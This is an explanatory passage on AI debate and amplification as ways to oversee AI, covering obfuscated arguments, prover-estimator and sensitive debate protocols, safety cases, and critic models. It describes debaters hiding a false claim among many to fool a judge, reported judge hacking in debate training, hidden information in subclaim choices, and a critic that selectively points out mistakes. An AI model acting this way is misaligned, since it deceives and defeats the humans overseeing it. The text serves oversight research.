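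They didn't expect this trick to fool a judge, because the dishonest argument looks very different from an honest one. In their physics examples, honest and dishonest arguments were harder to tell apart. Two honest arguments contained about 30 claims each when they were less than half complete. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a detail to side with the honest debater.

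A debater can construct such an argument without knowing where its flaw lies. Suppose the water company is going to break its promises. Bob knows this from long experience with similar companies, but can't explain how he knows. Alice defends the company with two claims:

- The filters will last for twenty years.
- If the filters last for twenty years, the company will keep its promises.

Exactly one of these claims is false. The second is false if the filters last, and the first is false if they don't (reading "if" as logicians do). Alice can defend each claim with two more of the same kind. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, of which one is false. If Bob picks a claim at random, he has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the false one.

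The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because an honest Alice might make 1,024 true claims and a dishonest Bob could insist that one of them must be wrong. Whether or not a claim is wrong, the judge sees a complicated argument and a critic who can't point to a mistake. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may only be able to establish what the debaters could have checked with their own computing power, which is much less than expected from the original proof.

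A tree of brief workers can run into the same problem. According to a reply in the comments under *Debate update*, the equivalent in iterated amplification is splitting a question into parts that include some the model doesn't know how to answer. A worker asked about one of Alice's 1,024 claims could reasonably reply that it is almost certainly true. If workers report only the likelier answer, the council receives 1,024 answers of "true" and reaches a false conclusion. A worker who sees only one claim also can't notice that at least one of the 1,024 must be false.

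A well-meaning worker has no reason to look for such a split, so it should arise less often than in debate, where a debater wins by finding one. Examining every claim properly might also reveal the false one. But iterated amplification avoids running the whole tree, and nobody can recognize every bad split without running it.

### Debate with limited computing power

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes doubly-efficient debate, a protocol that Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed in 2023. It avoids obfuscated arguments by making one debater, Alice, write out every step of her work. The other debater, Bob, points to one step that he thinks is wrong, and a human checks that step. The number of questions to the human stays the same however long the work is. The honest debater needs little more computing power than the task itself takes, even if the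 opponent has far more.

This works only if people can judge each step and Alice can write out all of them. When people's answers vary, the proof also requires that small errors in predicting them have a limited effect. If each predicted probability is off by at most δ, the probability of the final answer may change by at most Kδ, for some number K. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the number of samples a judge takes to settle a disputed step as

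192 × (150K)² × log 100.

For K = 1, that is about 20 million answers to a single question. The formula is designed to make a proof work, so it may greatly overstate what a real debate would need, but a number that doesn't grow with the length of the task can still be very large.

Writing out every step can also take a lot of computation. Suppose a model, Alice, solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and people would need 1,000 simpler steps to follow each one. The full record would have a million steps. Alice could instead write down her own 1,000 steps, let Bob choose one, and expand only that one, which takes 2,000 steps in total. But Bob then has to know which of the 1,000 steps is wrong, and obfuscated arguments become possible again.

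*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's role to that of an estimator. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and so on, until they reach one that a human can judge. If Alice got the direction right, her reward is larger the further off Bob's estimate was.

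Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither debater knows which it is. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, in which case his estimate will be off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by about one percentage point. She gains very little because she can't locate the flaw either.

An honest Alice can win if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority, ρ is 4. When a conclusion requires all q subclaims to be true, ρ rises to q, and debate is no faster than checking the whole tree.

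The guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't require stability, but it holds only on average over many questions. Bob may also need a great deal of computing power. The bound on his work contains the factor q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and more than ten billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also had to correct an earlier version of the main theorem, which defined stability incorrectly.

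Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) obtain a stronger result with simpler rules in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim to dispute.

Suppose Alice argues that most of 99 published papers support some conclusion. If she says 66 do when most do not, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them, so Bob has about a one in four chance of catching a lie by checking one of the 66 at random. If she says 50 do, a single mistake could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The new rules let him reject that argument because the majority is so narrow.

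With three such rounds of splitting, a full tree has about 970,000 claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4 in each round, Bob has at least a one in 64 chance of exposing a false conclusion in a single debate, so a few hundred debates should be enough to expose it. The guarantee holds for each individual question, and each side's best strategy is to follow the rules honestly whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

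These protocols deal with obfuscation partly by rejecting some true arguments. If the council's decision depends on a long chain of clauses in which every link matters, an honest adviser could understand the chain perfectly and still lose. Rejecting the adviser's argument is safer than accepting Alice's 1,024 claims about the filters, but the council would need another way to decide.

### From proofs to trained models

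The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how theory and experiments might together justify relying on a system trained through debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, including Irving, who also co-wrote the sketch, call prover-estimator debate a contribution to its theoretical side. They say the sketch still has many holes, and mention systematic human errors and debaters that hide information in their choice of subclaims.

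The experimental evidence is also incomplete. According to Li and colleagues, studies from 2023 and 2024 provide some evidence that debate helps certain limited language models judge other models' work more accurately. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which weak models could judge stronger ones in some conditions, but not when the gap in ability was too large. That limit matters for the council because its members may know far less than the models that advise them.

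Developers have also begun to train models this way. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 system for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. A July 2026 research update, *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, reports the hoped-for gain in accuracy, but also the exploitation of the judge that Irving and colleagues had worried about.

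### Putting a critic inside the tree

Irving and colleagues also proposed combining debate with amplification. They divide amplification among three models: one answers questions, one suggests sub-questions, and one combines the answers. The model that suggests sub-questions normally imitates a person, but they would train it to expose inconsistencies in the answers so that the combining model can detect the errors. Debate can also borrow from amplification by training debaters partly on statements that people have written.

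A critic can think of questions that no person would, and so can catch failures that short turns and small inputs don't prevent. When the worker on clause 14 quotes a cap, the critic might ask whether a later clause cancels it. When another worker says only that the city can leave "by giving a year's notice", the critic has a reason to ask what leaving would cost, which would reveal the 40 million dollars.

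A critic helps less with question 8, whether the company can do what it promises, because the disagreement may never narrow to a claim that another worker can check. Designers would also have reason to train the critic separately from the workers, so that it shares fewer of their mistakes.

Adding a critic also gives up part of the local-computation argument, because a model that searches for the most damaging question is a strong optimizer. Designers could limit the risk by letting the critic do no more than point to a step, as Bob does in doubly-efficient debate. Choosing one step out of a million takes about 20 bits, below Christiano's safer limit of 27, although the worker must still read the step.

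Even a critic that can only point to mistakes has some influence. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can keep winning with claims that are accurate enough while choosing among them to serve another purpose. A critic that wanted the city to sign could point out every mistake that made the contract look too expensive and ignore those that made it look too cheap. Designers could add a second critic with the opposite reward to find the mistakes the first one ignored, but the worker who hears both would then be judging a debate.
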